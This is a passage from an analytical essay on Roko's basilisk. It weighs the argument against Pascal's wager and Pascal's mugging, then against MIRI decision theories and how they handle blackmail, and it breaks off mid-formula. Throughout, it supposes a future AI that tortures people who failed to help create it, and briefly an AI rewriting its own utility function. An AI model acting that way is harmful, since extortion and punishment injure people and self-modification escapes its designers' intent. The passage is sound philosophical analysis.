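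Even where the policy benefits the AI on average, the AI would have no reason to apply it to everyone. By the time it can punish anyone, it may know a great deal about how each person came to expect punishment. If it finds that Anna got the idea from a forum post in 2010, and would have got it from the same post whatever the AI was going to do, then the threat had no influence on her. The AI should exempt such people even if punishing them would take very little effort, because their expectations never depended on the policy and exempting them would lose it no help.

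## After 2010: rival AIs with opposite demands, and very small probabilities

The replies so far consider what a single AI would gain by punishing Anna. Outside LessWrong, people more often object that Roko reinvented Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument for believing in God, and that his version fails for the same reason. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk*, a post on Freethought Blogs, calls it "a sort of a transhumanist Pascal's Wager". The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* also treats it as a variation on the wager.

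Blaise Pascal argued that someone who is unsure whether God exists should live as a believer. If God exists, she gains an infinite reward, and if not, she loses only some time and pleasure. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite reward, gives an infinite expected value, so it doesn't matter how unlikely God's existence is.

Philosophy Now's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* lists the main objections to Pascal's wager. People can't make themselves believe something because believing would benefit them, and it may be wrong to believe for that reason. It is unclear what an infinite reward means. Many gods are possible, and some might punish belief in the wrong one. Roko's argument avoids the problems about belief and infinity, because the AI demands money instead of faith and the punishment need only be finite, but it still faces the problem of many possible gods.

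### An opposite for every AI

*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical God of Atheism who hides to test people's skepticism and tortures anyone who believes in him. If he is as likely as Pascal's God, believing is no safer than not believing.

RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* applies the many-gods objection to AI. If Anna helps one AI out of fear, another might punish her for helping. The article's example is AM, the computer in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", which tortures the last five humans because it hates humanity for creating it. According to the article, Yudkowsky raised the possibility of an opposing AI in the original 2010 discussion, and Roko said in 2020 that his argument was open to this objection.

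To include such rivals, Anna can write her condition for helping as a sum over possible AIs. She has reason to help when

Σ *pᵢ* × *Hᵢ* × *dᵢ* > *C*.

Here *pᵢ* is the chance that AI number *i* will exist and carry out its punishment, *Hᵢ* is the harm, and *C* is what a person gives up by helping. The demand *dᵢ* is +1 if the AI punishes people who refuse to help, −1 if it punishes people who help, and 0 if it treats both alike.

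Suppose Anna is considering a gift to the builders of AI A, which would cost her 50 units.

| Possible AI | Chance | Harm | Whom it punishes | Change in expected harm if she gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wants to exist sooner | 3% | 1,000 | People who did not help A | −30 |
| B is a rival of A | 2% | 1,000 | People who helped A | +20 |
| C opposes extortion | 1% | 1,000 | People who gave in to A's threat | +10 |
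| Total | | | | 0 |

The terms cancel, so Anna would give up 50 units without reducing the expected harm. Her gift could still be a bad trade if they didn't cancel exactly. If A's chance were 3.1%, for example, she would give up 50 units to reduce the expected harm by 1.

But suppose that A's chance is 3.1% and each punishment is a million units instead of a thousand. The gift then reduces the expected harm by 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 units, so she should give. When all the harms are equal, she should give if the difference between the chances is greater than *C*/*H*, which is 5 percentage points for a harm of 1,000 and 5 in 100 million for a harm of a billion.

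### Some AIs are likelier than others

The many-gods objection is weaker if AIs that want help are clearly more likely than AIs that punish it. *Many gods refutation and instrumental goals proper one*, a LessWrong post, notes that AIs with very different goals might all benefit if people donated to AI research. An AI can pursue its goals only once it exists, so almost any goal gives it some reason to want to exist sooner. An AI that punishes help, like AM, needs a much more unusual motive.

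In an earlier discussion of the same idea, a commenter objected that "AI isn't pulled randomly out of mindspace". Developers build AIs to be useful, and most possible minds would do nothing useful. The AIs that people might build are therefore a tiny and unrepresentative fraction of the possible ones, and the commenter concluded that many-gods arguments "don't work automatically".

The writer still thought the objection worked, because an AI might punish people for not having followed it in particular. Suppose each of ten projects has a 1% chance of building a superintelligence that inflicts 1,000 units of harm on each person who did not help. If all ten AIs would accept a gift to AI research in general, Anna can remove 100 units of expected harm by giving 50, so she should give. If each AI counts only gifts to its own builders, giving 50 removes only 10 units of expected harm, so she should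 keep her money. The second assumption is more plausible if the projects are racing, because a gift that helps one project win makes the other nine AIs less likely to exist.

Roko's defender can also point out that far more people have imagined Roko's AI than AI B, and a threat can't influence people who have never thought of it. This argument doesn't apply to AM, which punishes out of hatred whether or not anyone expected it. Being better known also doesn't make Roko's AI more likely to be built.

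Anna might say that she has no idea which demands are likelier, so she should treat them as equally likely. Weatherson's objection to Elga applies here too, since not knowing which is likelier is different from knowing that they are equally likely. She can decide with rough probabilities if the harms are moderate, but if they are enormous, even a small error could change what she should do.

### Pascal's mugging

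Yudkowsky described the general problem in October 2007, almost three years before Roko's post. In *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it.

The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes. 3^^^^3 is vastly larger still, but takes only a few symbols to write.

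This matters for a reasoner who gives higher probability to hypotheses that a shorter program can express, as Nelson's AI did. The stranger's claim is complicated, so its probability is tiny. But he can add one symbol that makes the number of victims enormously larger and the claim only slightly more complicated. The harm therefore grows much faster than the probability falls. If the reasoner maximizes expected value, she should pay him and let such claims decide everything else she does.

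Yudkowsky thought the many-gods objection was a good answer to Pascal's original wager. If every god offers an infinite reward, the expected values are all infinite, and it is easy to argue that they cancel. Finite stakes cancel only if the probabilities and harms balance. Otherwise, "whatever tiny differentials existed" would dominate the decision. He would not have paid the stranger himself, but he could not say exactly why, and he worried that an AI built to follow the calculation would pay.

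One reader objected that refusing was just as likely to save the victims as to kill them. Another answered that the stranger had said what he would do, and people keep their word more often than chance would predict. A third thought that someone who opens with an outrageous and self-serving claim should not get that benefit of the doubt. Anna has even less evidence, because no AI has told her anything.

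*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) turns the threat into an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him tomorrow by magic. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day and thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will keep his promise, whatever it is. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected return is 100 happy days for a wallet worth one, so Pascal hands it over. He accepts that his utility has no upper limit, that twice as many happy days are twice as good, and that neither risk nor delay counts against an offer.

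The same reasoning applies to Anna. The probability she assigns to a punishment must fall at least as fast as its severity grows, or she can always imagine one severe enough to make her comply.

Her sum might not even have an answer. Suppose she numbers the possible AIs, and AI number *n* has a chance of 1 in (100 × 2ⁿ) and inflicts a harm of 100 × 2ⁿ. Odd-numbered AIs punish refusal and even-numbered ones punish helping. Each odd term is then +1 and each even term is −1, so the running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and she can't use expected value to decide whether to help.

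### The remedies and what they cost

Philosophers call a decision rule *fanatical* if it lets tiny probabilities of enormous stakes determine what to do. Most remedies for Pascal's mugging limit the stakes, the probabilities, or the way the two combine.

#### Limiting the stakes

If Anna's utility is *bounded*, there is a limit to how bad any outcome can be for her. If that limit is a million units, she should give up 50 units only if doing so lowers her chance of the worst outcome by more than 1 in 20,000, however terrible a punishment she imagines.

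Such a limit makes her almost indifferent between very bad outcomes. If a million years of torture already counts as 999,999 units, another billion years can add at most one more, so she would hardly care about preventing them. The same applies to deaths if she is an altruist. Raising the limit would make her more sensitive to real differences between catastrophes, but a high limit leaves her open to muggers again. A limit also helps little if the probability is not tiny. At Roko's own figure of 1 in 500, a harm of a million units still has an expected harm of 2,000 units.

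*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes an AI that wants only to make paperclips, and someone who threatens to destroy paperclips on a cosmic scale unless it gives him a few resources. Even a 1 in a trillion chance that the threat is real might be enough to make the AI comply. It may therefore have a reason to change its own utility function so that such threats no longer work, although it would then no longer want exactly what it wanted before.

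#### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Anna could instead treat any probability below some threshold, such as one in a million, as zero. Hiller and Hasan (2023) think this is irrational, and *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* continues Bostrom's dialogue partly to explain why. Their mugger points out that he might knock Pascal out in ten seconds plus one quadrillionth of a second, or plus two quadrillionths, and so on. The probability of each possibility is far below any threshold, but Pascal should obviously step back.

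Anna could likewise divide "an AI will punish me" into millions of versions by the exact moment it happens. If she ignored each one, she would ignore the whole danger even if it were 10% likely. So she needs a rule for how finely to divide the possibilities, and the threshold doesn't provide one.

The threshold might also rule out good reasons for acting. Balfour (2021), in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, describes a version of the mugging that involves no magic, only plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action affects it. Some of the donors Roko was writing for gave money because of similar calculations. If Anna ignores such small chances when an AI threatens her, she must also ignore the small chance that her gift would prevent a catastrophe.

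#### Making larger claims less credible

A natural response to the mugger is that the more he promises, the less likely he is to deliver. Baumann makes this reply to Bostrom in *Counting on numbers* (2009), and notes that Bostrom's Pascal starts to make the same point. Pascal puts the chance of getting back 100 livres at 1 in 1,000, and the chance of getting back 20,000 much lower.

Hiller and Hasan show how hard it is to choose the right rate at which probability should fall as the promise grows. Their Pascal says that the chance of receiving *x* days of bliss is 1 in 10⁶ × (*x* + 1,000), so the expected value of any promise is less than a millionth of a day. The mugger answers that if he promises *x* days, his boss will have 2ˣ others silently make the same promise. The expected value again has no limit. Pascal can replace *x* with 2ˣ in his formula, but he admits that his only reason is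 to keep his wallet.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a more principled rate in a comment under Yudkowsky's post. If a vast number of people exist, very few of them can decide what happens to all the others, so the chance that a random stranger has such power should fall as the number of supposed victims rises. Yudkowsky later objected that this rule would require people to reject a theory on which they could affect vast numbers of others, even if the evidence for it seemed overwhelming. The rule also protects Anna less than it protects the stranger's target, because Roko's AI threatens to torture only her, perhaps for a very long time.

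Anna has her own reason to think longer punishments less likely, since they use more of the AI's resources. But this doesn't show that the probability falls fast enough to offset the greater harm. An AI that could torture her for a million years might lose little by continuing for a billion.

#### Looking for the missing alternatives

Hiller and Hasan prefer a "many muggers" reply, which keeps expected value and still counts small probabilities. In their dialogue, a stranger asks what else might happen if Pascal refuses. Someone else in the alley might give him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss *because* he refused. The mugger has drawn Pascal's attention to one remote possibility and left its counterparts out of the calculation. Pascal may ignore the mugger's offer if he sees that refusing could bring equally good outcomes that are just as likely.

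This does not let him ignore every small risk. Driving a car has a small chance of worsening climate change and an even smaller chance of improving it, so the two do not cancel out. Stepping away from the mugger also makes every version of being knocked out less likely.

For Anna, this reply is a careful version of the many-gods objection. She thinks of Roko's AI because he wrote about it, which is no evidence that it is more likely than an AI with the opposite demand. But she still has to judge whether the two sides balance. Hiller and Hasan's stranger concedes that if they do not, perhaps Pascal should accept the offer. An AI's interest in existing sooner might upset the balance.

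Pascal has another reason to doubt the mugger. Someone with unlimited magical powers would probably not need a wallet, so trying to get one is evidence that the mugger has no such powers. This argument helps Anna less, because Roko's AI wants her money for the period before it has any power.

*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) gives the dialogue a different continuation, in which a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his estimates of expected utility. They consider how far this would help him plan for future muggings. Anna has good reason to distrust her estimate that one AI is 0.1 percentage points more likely than another. Allowing for error should bring that difference closer to zero, but if it remains even slightly above zero, a large enough harm will still outweigh what she would give up by helping.

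#### Giving up expected value

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) compares ways for an agent to choose when it is unsure which moral theory is true. In its example, a robot has only 1% credence in a theory that rates one action at −10,000 and another at −1,000. That theory contributes 0.01 × 9,000 = 90 units to the difference in expected value, which is enough to determine the choice if the other theories rate the two actions about equally. The paper measures a method's fanaticism by how little credence a set of theories can have and still determine the choice. Maximizing expected value is fanatical by this measure, and so is choosing the action whose worst rating is least bad. Averaging the ratings after trimming the extremes avoids some fanaticism, and using the median rating avoids it completely.

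If Anna applied the median rule to possible AIs, she would refuse whenever she thought punishment less than 50% likely. But under the same rule she would never insure her house, because it probably won't burn down.

*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) proposes a different rule, based on *stochastic dominance*. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching at least one level. Refusing gives Anna the best chance of losing nothing, while helping may give her a better chance of avoiding torture. Neither option dominates, so the rule lets her refuse. On its own, the rule would also let her turn down many excellent ordinary gambles. The paper argues that uncertainty about everything else that affects the world's value removes much of this freedom, except when the argument for an option depends on a sufficiently tiny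 probability.

Nobody has found a remedy without a drawback, and there is a general reason for this. A 99% chance of ten years' torture seems worse than a certainty of one year, and a 98% chance of a hundred years seems worse still. If Anna keeps multiplying the harm by ten and the probability by 0.99, after 2,000 steps the probability is about 1 in 540 million. If each step makes things worse, this tiny chance of an enormous harm must be worse than the certain year. To deny that, she must either say that at some step a harm ten times greater does not outweigh a slightly lower probability, or deny that a series of changes for the worse always leaves her worse off.

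### Where Roko's argument differs from Pascal's

Pascal's wager needs only probabilities, values and the rule that one should maximize expected value. Roko's AI, like Bob in his dealings with Alice, would punish people only because predicting the punishment could make them help, whereas the reward from Pascal's God does not depend on believers having predicted it. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* points out that, as a result, Roko's threat applies only to people who know about it and believe it, while the wager is meant to apply to everyone.

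Some replies to one argument therefore fail against the other.

| Reply | Pascal's wager | Pascal's mugging | Roko's argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else may demand the opposite | Strong, because infinite stakes can tie | Works if the finite stakes balance | Works if they balance, or nearly balance and the harms are moderate |
| Infinite values make no sense | Works | Does not apply | Does not apply |
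| Carrying out the threat or promise would gain nothing | Does not apply to a God who needs no gain | Makes the mugger less credible | Works unless the AI reasons timelessly and people's expectations depend on its policy |
| Ignoring threats removes the motive for making them | Fails if God punishes people anyway | May stop Yudkowsky's mugger, but not Bostrom's | Works only if the AI responds to predicted refusal |

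The last row draws on a 2010 LessWrong post, *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*. The post argues that committing to ignore all blackmail protects people from Yudkowsky's mugger but not from Bostrom's, who threatens nobody and offers a trade that would benefit both sides.

Both arguments apply to someone who accepts the replies to Roko but is not completely certain of them. Suppose Anna thinks there is a one in a million chance that the replies are all mistaken and that an AI will punish her for refusing to help it. If the punishment is a harm of 1,000 units, the expected harm is a thousandth of a unit, and she can ignore it. If it is a billion units, the expected harm is 1,000 units, and she should help the AI unless possible punishments for helping offset this. She only needs to believe that Roko's reasoning might be sound. Better arguments about the AI's incentives could lower the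 probability, but if her utility has no limit, she can always imagine a harm large enough to compensate.

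## 2014 to 2020: refusing to pay as a policy

Anna might be able to lower the chance of punishment herself by being someone who doesn't give in to threats. LessWrong commenters suggested this for both Dave and the countess in 2010, but nobody showed how an agent could reason her way to refusing once a threat had arrived, when she would clearly lose less by paying. Between 2014 and 2017, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed models in which an agent could reason her way to refusing.

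### Counterfactual blackmail

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) imagine an AI that has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher obtains its source code, which lets her predict its behavior perfectly. She has written a virus that would crash the market and cost her and the AI at least $150 million each. Once she releases it, the virus stays dormant for a day, and only a payment of $100 million from the AI can stop it. She hates risk, so she will release it only if she is quite sure the AI will pay.

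Under CDT, the AI should pay, because the virus is already out when the demand arrives, and paying loses $100 million while refusing loses $150 million. EDT gives the same answer, because the AI already knows about the virus and refusing would only be evidence of a bigger loss. The researcher can predict this from the AI's code, so she releases the virus. She would not have released it if the AI had been certain to refuse.

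The virus makes the researcher's threat credible because she cannot back down later, much as Schelling's driver makes his threat credible by speeding up until he cannot stop.

A CDT agent would have preferred to be a refuser. Someone who follows CDT and is building an AI for this situation should make it refuse. If the AI is warned before the theft, it should rewrite itself to refuse, because the researcher would then steal a program that doesn't pay. This suggests that designers could start with a CDT agent and let it correct its own faults.

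### Retro-blackmail

That plan fails if the researcher already has the AI's original code. In *retro-blackmail*, the amounts of money are the same, but the AI gets its chance to rewrite itself after she steals the code and before she decides whether to release the virus. She knows the AI will have this chance and uses the stolen code to predict whether it will rewrite itself.

A CDT agent treats the prediction as fixed, since nothing it does now can affect the stolen code. Its losses, in millions of dollars, then look like this:

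| | The code predicts a rewrite | The code predicts no rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| The AI rewrites itself to refuse | 0 | 150 |
| The AI stays as it is | 0 | 100 |

Rewriting never helps in this table and could lose the AI another $50 million, so the AI stays as it is. Soares and Fallenstein note that if it were sure the prediction was "no rewrite", it would even pay $49 million to avoid being changed. But the prediction comes from the AI's own program, so only the top left and bottom right cells can occur. The AI therefore loses $100 million when it could have lost nothing. Clara's twin makes the same mistake under CDT when she defects.

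A CDT agent will therefore fix itself only for problems that begin after the repair. Anyone with its original code can still confront it with a problem that began earlier, and that code existed before the agent made any decision. According to Soares and Fallenstein, EDT agents have a similar fault.

EDT agents can also be tricked into paying without a threat. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would lose it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is real. She then sends a message asking for $100 million in only two cases: there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and the AI will refuse. Once the message arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so an EDT agent pays. It gets the message 99.6% of the time and loses $100.2 million on average, including losses from scandals. An agent that refuses loses only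 $0.6 million on average. CDT agents also refuse, because paying cannot prevent a scandal.

An agent needs both of UDT's main ideas to refuse in all of these cases. The first, choosing a policy instead of an act, is enough for counterfactual blackmail. Retro-blackmail also requires the second, assuming that every copy of the agent's program gives the same output. A CDT agent that chose policies would still pay there, because it would treat the stolen program's behavior as independent of its own.

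### Mechanical blackmail

FDT combines these two ideas. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes it as CDT with two changes. The agent chooses a decision rule without first taking her observations into account, and she counts logical dependence as well as physical causation.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the theory with a case they call *mechanical blackmail*. A blackmailer has information that, if published, would do $1,000,000 of damage both to herself and to Fiona, who follows FDT. She has written a program that sends Fiona a letter demanding $1,000 and publishes the information unless Fiona pays within 24 hours. The blackmailer can't stop the program once it starts. She predicts Fiona perfectly and starts it only if she expects Fiona to pay.

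Suppose Fiona opens the letter. Followers of CDT and EDT would pay the $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000. Fiona compares two hypothetical worlds instead:

- Her decision function outputs "pay" when she gets a letter. The blackmailer foresees this and starts the program, so Fiona gets the letter and loses $1,000.
- Her decision function outputs "refuse" when she gets a letter. The blackmailer foresees this and does nothing, so Fiona gets no letter and loses nothing.

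The second world is better, so she refuses even with the letter in her hand.

Under FDT, she uses the letter to identify which decision she faces, namely what to do on receiving a letter. She would have faced a different decision if no letter had come. But she does not treat the letter as proof that refusing will leave her worse off. She should consider that she might have seen something different if her decision were different.

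If the blackmailer is perfect, Fiona never has to go through with this, because the blackmailer won't send letters to people who would refuse. The case is harder if the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes.

#### How often the blackmailer can be wrong

Suppose the blackmailer has a 0.09% chance of wrongly expecting a refuser to pay. If Fiona's policy is to pay, she loses $1,000 for certain. If it is to refuse, she gets a letter 0.09% of the time and then loses $1,000,000. Her average loss from refusing is 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900, so she should still refuse.

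Among 10,000 people who would refuse to pay, about nine get letters, and they lose $9 million in total. If all 10,000 would pay, they all get letters and lose $10 million in total.

To find the break-even point, let *e* be the chance that a refuser gets a letter, *C* the price of paying and *H* the harm. If payers always get letters, refusing is the better policy when

*e* × *H* < *C*, or *e* < *C*/*H*.

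For Fiona, this is $1,000 ÷ $1,000,000, or 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares say that she would pay if the error rate were 0.011%, but that looks like a slip, because at that rate refusing would lose her only $110 on average. At 0.11% it would lose her $1,100 on average, so she should pay.

The threshold varies widely with the size of the demand. The last row uses a $1 demand from an objection to FDT, with ruin valued at $1,000,000.

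| Case | Price of paying | Harm of refusing | Refusing is better if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual blackmail | $100 million | $150 million | 66.7% |
| Mechanical blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| A demand for $1 | $1 | $1,000,000 | 0.0001% |

FDT therefore doesn't always forbid paying blackmailers. A blackmailer who demands very little can profit from FDT agents unless she hardly ever threatens people who would refuse. The error rate must also include threats she makes out of carelessness or spite. If she would threaten a refuser just as readily as a payer, refusing doesn't prevent threats, so Fiona should pay.

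### Paying one dollar to avoid ruin

The $1 demand comes from *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the referee's report by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz. Somebody has committed an indiscretion that would ruin her if exposed, and she can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting people but not infallible. The target is certain that nothing similar will happen to her again, so refusing can't earn her a useful reputation.

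Schwarz thinks someone who has already been blackmailed would be insane not to pay, because she can no longer avoid the blackmail and can only choose between losing $1 and being ruined. An FDT agent may point out that people who refuse to pay seldom get such demands, but Schwarz asks how that is "even relevant" to someone who has already received one.

By the calculation above, an FDT agent would also pay if the blackmailer threatened more than one in a million refusers. The theories disagree only if the blackmailer is more accurate than that. An FDT agent is therefore very unlikely to end up in the position of Schwarz's target, but this does not help an agent who is already in it.

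Followers of FDT do better than followers of CDT if one counts everybody, but worse if one counts only people with letters. The nine unlucky refusers in Fiona's case would each have saved $999,000 by paying. Schwarz accepts that an engineer might prefer to build agents that follow FDT, but he thinks a fairer test of a decision theory is how well it handles many different problems, however they came about. He admits that he cannot prove this to someone who disagrees.

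Some defenders of FDT reply that the target shouldn't be sure she has really received a letter. To predict her, the blackmailer has to model her reading one, and the modeled version of her would have the same thoughts. Soares and Fallenstein similarly describe their AI as acting as if it couldn't tell whether it was seeing the virus or was part of the researcher's prediction. Dr. Evil surrenders because of much the same doubt, but here it gives the target a reason to refuse. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is the real version of himself, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical.

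He also gives a case where followers of FDT seem to do worse even on average. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He thinks his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT had meant not having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So under FDT he should have children, even though he already exists whatever he chooses. One commenter replied that if every generation reasoned like this, the story would need a first ancestor who had children for some other reason.

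A punishing AI might reason like the son. It already exists, so punishing Anna can't help to create it. But it might think that if its decision theory had advised against punishment, fewer people would have helped and it might never have existed. People who find the son's reasoning absurd have the same reason to doubt that the AI would punish her.

### A certain loss

The philosopher William MacAskill (2019) generalizes Schwarz's objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He proposes a principle called *Guaranteed Payoffs*, which says that someone who knows exactly what each option will give her should take the one that gives her the most. He thinks every decision theory should satisfy this principle, and he uses a case called Bomb to show that FDT does not.

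The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. Long ago, a predictor simulated her and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation showed her taking the right one. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times, and left a note explaining that the prediction was "right".

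Under CDT and EDT, the woman should pay $100 and live. FDT instead recommends taking the left box and burning, because if her decision function output "left", the predictor would almost certainly not have put a bomb in it.

Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's critique, defends this answer. He judges a policy by its expected value before anyone knows what the predictor did. A policy of taking the right box always loses $100, while a policy of taking the left box has a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of death, so the left box is better unless she values her life at more than $10²⁶. He compares the objection that she can see the bomb to a gambler calling a good bet foolish because he lost.

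MacAskill finds this way of scoring unconvincing. Suppose a man thought he preferred avocado sandwiches but has since learned that he likes hummus better. Avocado is the best choice according to his earlier beliefs, yet he should obviously eat hummus. Demski replies that, even according to those earlier beliefs, the best policy is to eat whichever sandwich he turns out to like. An FDT agent can use evidence in this way. The problem arises only when someone has chosen what evidence to show her by predicting her response.

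This answers the sandwich example but not Bomb, because the gambler can't take back his bet, while the woman in Bomb hasn't chosen yet and can still save herself for $100. Writers on LessWrong were still discussing MacAskill's critique in July 2026.

MacAskill judges acts and dispositions separately, as do the defenders of CDT who would cultivate a disposition to take one box. He thinks the right act for someone with a letter is to pay, even though it may be right to be the sort of person who refuses. Demski objects that a follower of CDT who could choose her future decision procedure would often choose FDT, while a follower of FDT would keep her own, and he counts this in FDT's favor.

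### Death in Damascus

In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), Levinstein and Soares defend functional decision theory by arguing that followers of causal decision theory mistakenly treat accurate predictions as fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares base a version of the argument on an old story.

Death tells a woman in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow, and he knows in advance where she will be. She values survival at $1,000,000, and she can either stay or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo. Under FDT, she accepts that Death will find her either way, so she stays and saves the $1,000.

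Under CDT, she treats Death's destination as independent of her choice. If she expects to stay, she expects Death in Damascus, so fleeing looks as if it would save her. Once she expects to flee, staying looks better. One proposed solution leaves her undecided, with a 50.05% chance of staying. Both options then seem to be worth $499,500, since staying gives 0.4995 × $1,000,000 and fleeing gives 0.5005 × $1,000,000 − $1,000.

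Now someone offers her, for $1, a truly random coin that even Death can't predict. Letting it decide would give her a real 50% chance of survival. But she calculates that using the coin is worth $499,500, since she would survive half the time and pay to flee half the time. That is no more than she already expects without the coin, so she doesn't buy it, and she dies.

A CDT agent makes the same assumption about blackmail when she imagines refusing while the letter stays in her hand. Schwarz says most defenders of CDT don't agree that it gives wrong answers in cases like this. Even if it does, the argument supports only one of the two changes that separate FDT from CDT. The woman in Damascus hasn't seen where Death is going, but Fiona has seen the letter. A follower of EDT would also stay in Damascus and buy the coin, but would still pay the blackmailer. To justify refusing, one also has to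 show that an agent should choose her policy as if she had not yet read the letter.

### Which predictions count

MacAskill's other main objection is that FDT often makes no definite recommendation, because there is no fact about whether two physical systems are running the same algorithm. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one whose display is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. The two compute different things if the minus sign means the same in both countries, but the same thing if it means the opposite abroad. He thinks the answer depends entirely on how people interpret the symbols. If so, there is also no fact about whether a predictor is running Fiona's algorithm.

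Many predictors don't model anyone's reasoning. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. On the most natural reading of FDT, the prediction is then merely correlated with the player's choice, so the player should take both boxes. A blackmailer might likewise send letters to everyone in a town where most people pay. Fiona would get a letter whatever she was going to decide, so refusing would ruin her without preventing the blackmail.

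Some cases fall in between, such as a predictor who only partly understands what she is doing. MacAskill finds it implausible that the right choice should suddenly change at some point in this range.

Demski accepts that the lack of a theory of logical counterfactuals is a serious problem for FDT. He would consider it damning if any other theory could avoid it, but he thinks CDT and EDT face it too when an agent is a program that can reason about its own code. He suggests treating the dependence between two systems as part of the agent's own view of the world, as Bayesians already treat prior probabilities. Sudden switches in FDT's decisions don't worry him, because a tiny change in expected value can also flip a decision under CDT.

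His answer lets an FDT agent make decisions, but two careful agents could then disagree about whether a given blackmailer is predicting them. This disagreement doesn't arise in Fiona's case because Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate that the blackmailer's prediction depends on her decision.

### Anna and a responsive AI

A *responsive threatener* threatens only those it predicts will comply. If Anna's AI is responsive and can tell that no threat would have made her comply, it has no reason to punish her. Refusing gives no protection against an *unresponsive threatener*, which threatens and punishes its target regardless of what it predicts the target will do.

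Anna's bank statements will show the AI that she didn't help, so it doesn't have to predict her choice. It does have to work out whether she would have helped if she had believed in the punishment. Her refusal alone doesn't settle this, because someone who was frightened and nearly gave in would have the same bank statements.

Let *e* now be the chance that the AI mistakes a firm refuser for someone it could have influenced, and punishes her. Suppose the AI has a 10% chance of existing and its punishment is a harm of 1,000 units. Anna can remove the danger by helping, but she would lose 50 units. If she refuses, she loses 0.10 × *e* × 1,000 = 100*e* units on average. Refusing is better than helping if *e* is below 50%, so she has no reason to help a responsive AI unless it misjudges firm refusers more than half the time.

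If the harm is a million units, *e* has to be below 0.05%, or one refuser in 2,000. A policy of refusing therefore doesn't completely remove the problem of enormous imagined punishments. An AI has a reason to avoid such mistakes if it loses something by punishing people, but it has less reason if it loses almost nothing.

In one respect, Anna is better off than the targets in these stories. Nobody stole a copy of her mind before she decided what to do, and the AI will learn about her from records she is still creating. If she becomes a firm refuser now, that will cause the AI to find evidence of it. She can therefore adopt the policy for purely causal reasons, as the stock-trading AI could if it were warned before the theft. Schwarz's objection also doesn't apply to her, because no letter has come and she may still be able to avoid the threat.

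### Can a person adopt the policy?

Anna doesn't have to follow FDT for this to work. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that Newcomb's predictor doesn't care how or why people take one box, as long as they do so predictably. Fiona's blackmailer would also leave alone people who were sure to refuse, whatever their reasons.

Pride is one such reason. Schwarz points out that blackmailers would rarely threaten a vengeful CDT agent, because she would rather ruin them along with herself than submit. He thinks evolution may have favored feelings like these instead of a different decision theory. But pride would have to be very strong to replace FDT completely. In Fiona's position, a CDT agent would refuse only if she valued defiance at more than $999,000.

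In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) simulates competition among followers of FDT, CDT and EDT, then argues for extending FDT to human problems. MacDermott and colleagues note that people rarely meet exact copies of themselves or near-perfect predictors, while AI systems have code that others can copy or inspect. A human blackmailer usually can't tell a firm refuser from someone bluffing. A superintelligence might be able to, which would make a policy of refusing to pay more useful to Anna than it is in ordinary life.

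It also means that announcing a resolution to refuse isn't enough, because the AI would try to predict what she would do if she were really frightened. If she would change her mind once she believed the threat, a good predictor would count her as someone who complies.

Selfishness makes such resolutions harder to keep. In the discussion of MacAskill's critique, one commenter considered a selfish person who sees the bomb and doesn't know whether she is real or simulated. Her choice makes no difference to her if she is simulated, because she will stop existing as soon as she chooses, but the left box will burn her if she is real, so she should take the right one. UDT can't represent her preferences, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking any person in them as "me".

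Another commenter replied that before opening her eyes, the same person would want to bind herself to take the left box. The first commenter answered that the person had not done so. Without some future technology for changing their own minds, people probably can't make such a commitment "truly binding".

A resolution to refuse can protect someone even if they might break it. Fiona's blackmailer gains $1,000 if paid and loses $1,000,000 if not, so she profits on average only if the chance that Fiona gives in is above 99.9%. If Fiona had even a 1% chance of refusing, the blackmailer would lose money on average. The researcher with the virus gains $100 million or loses $150 million, so she profits on average only if her target's chance of giving in is above 60%.

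Anna's AI has less to lose. In the earlier example, her help was worth 10 to the AI, punishing her lost it 2, and she had a 5% chance of helping without any threat. The threat is then worthwhile if

(*k* − 0.05) × 10 > (1 − *k*) × 2,

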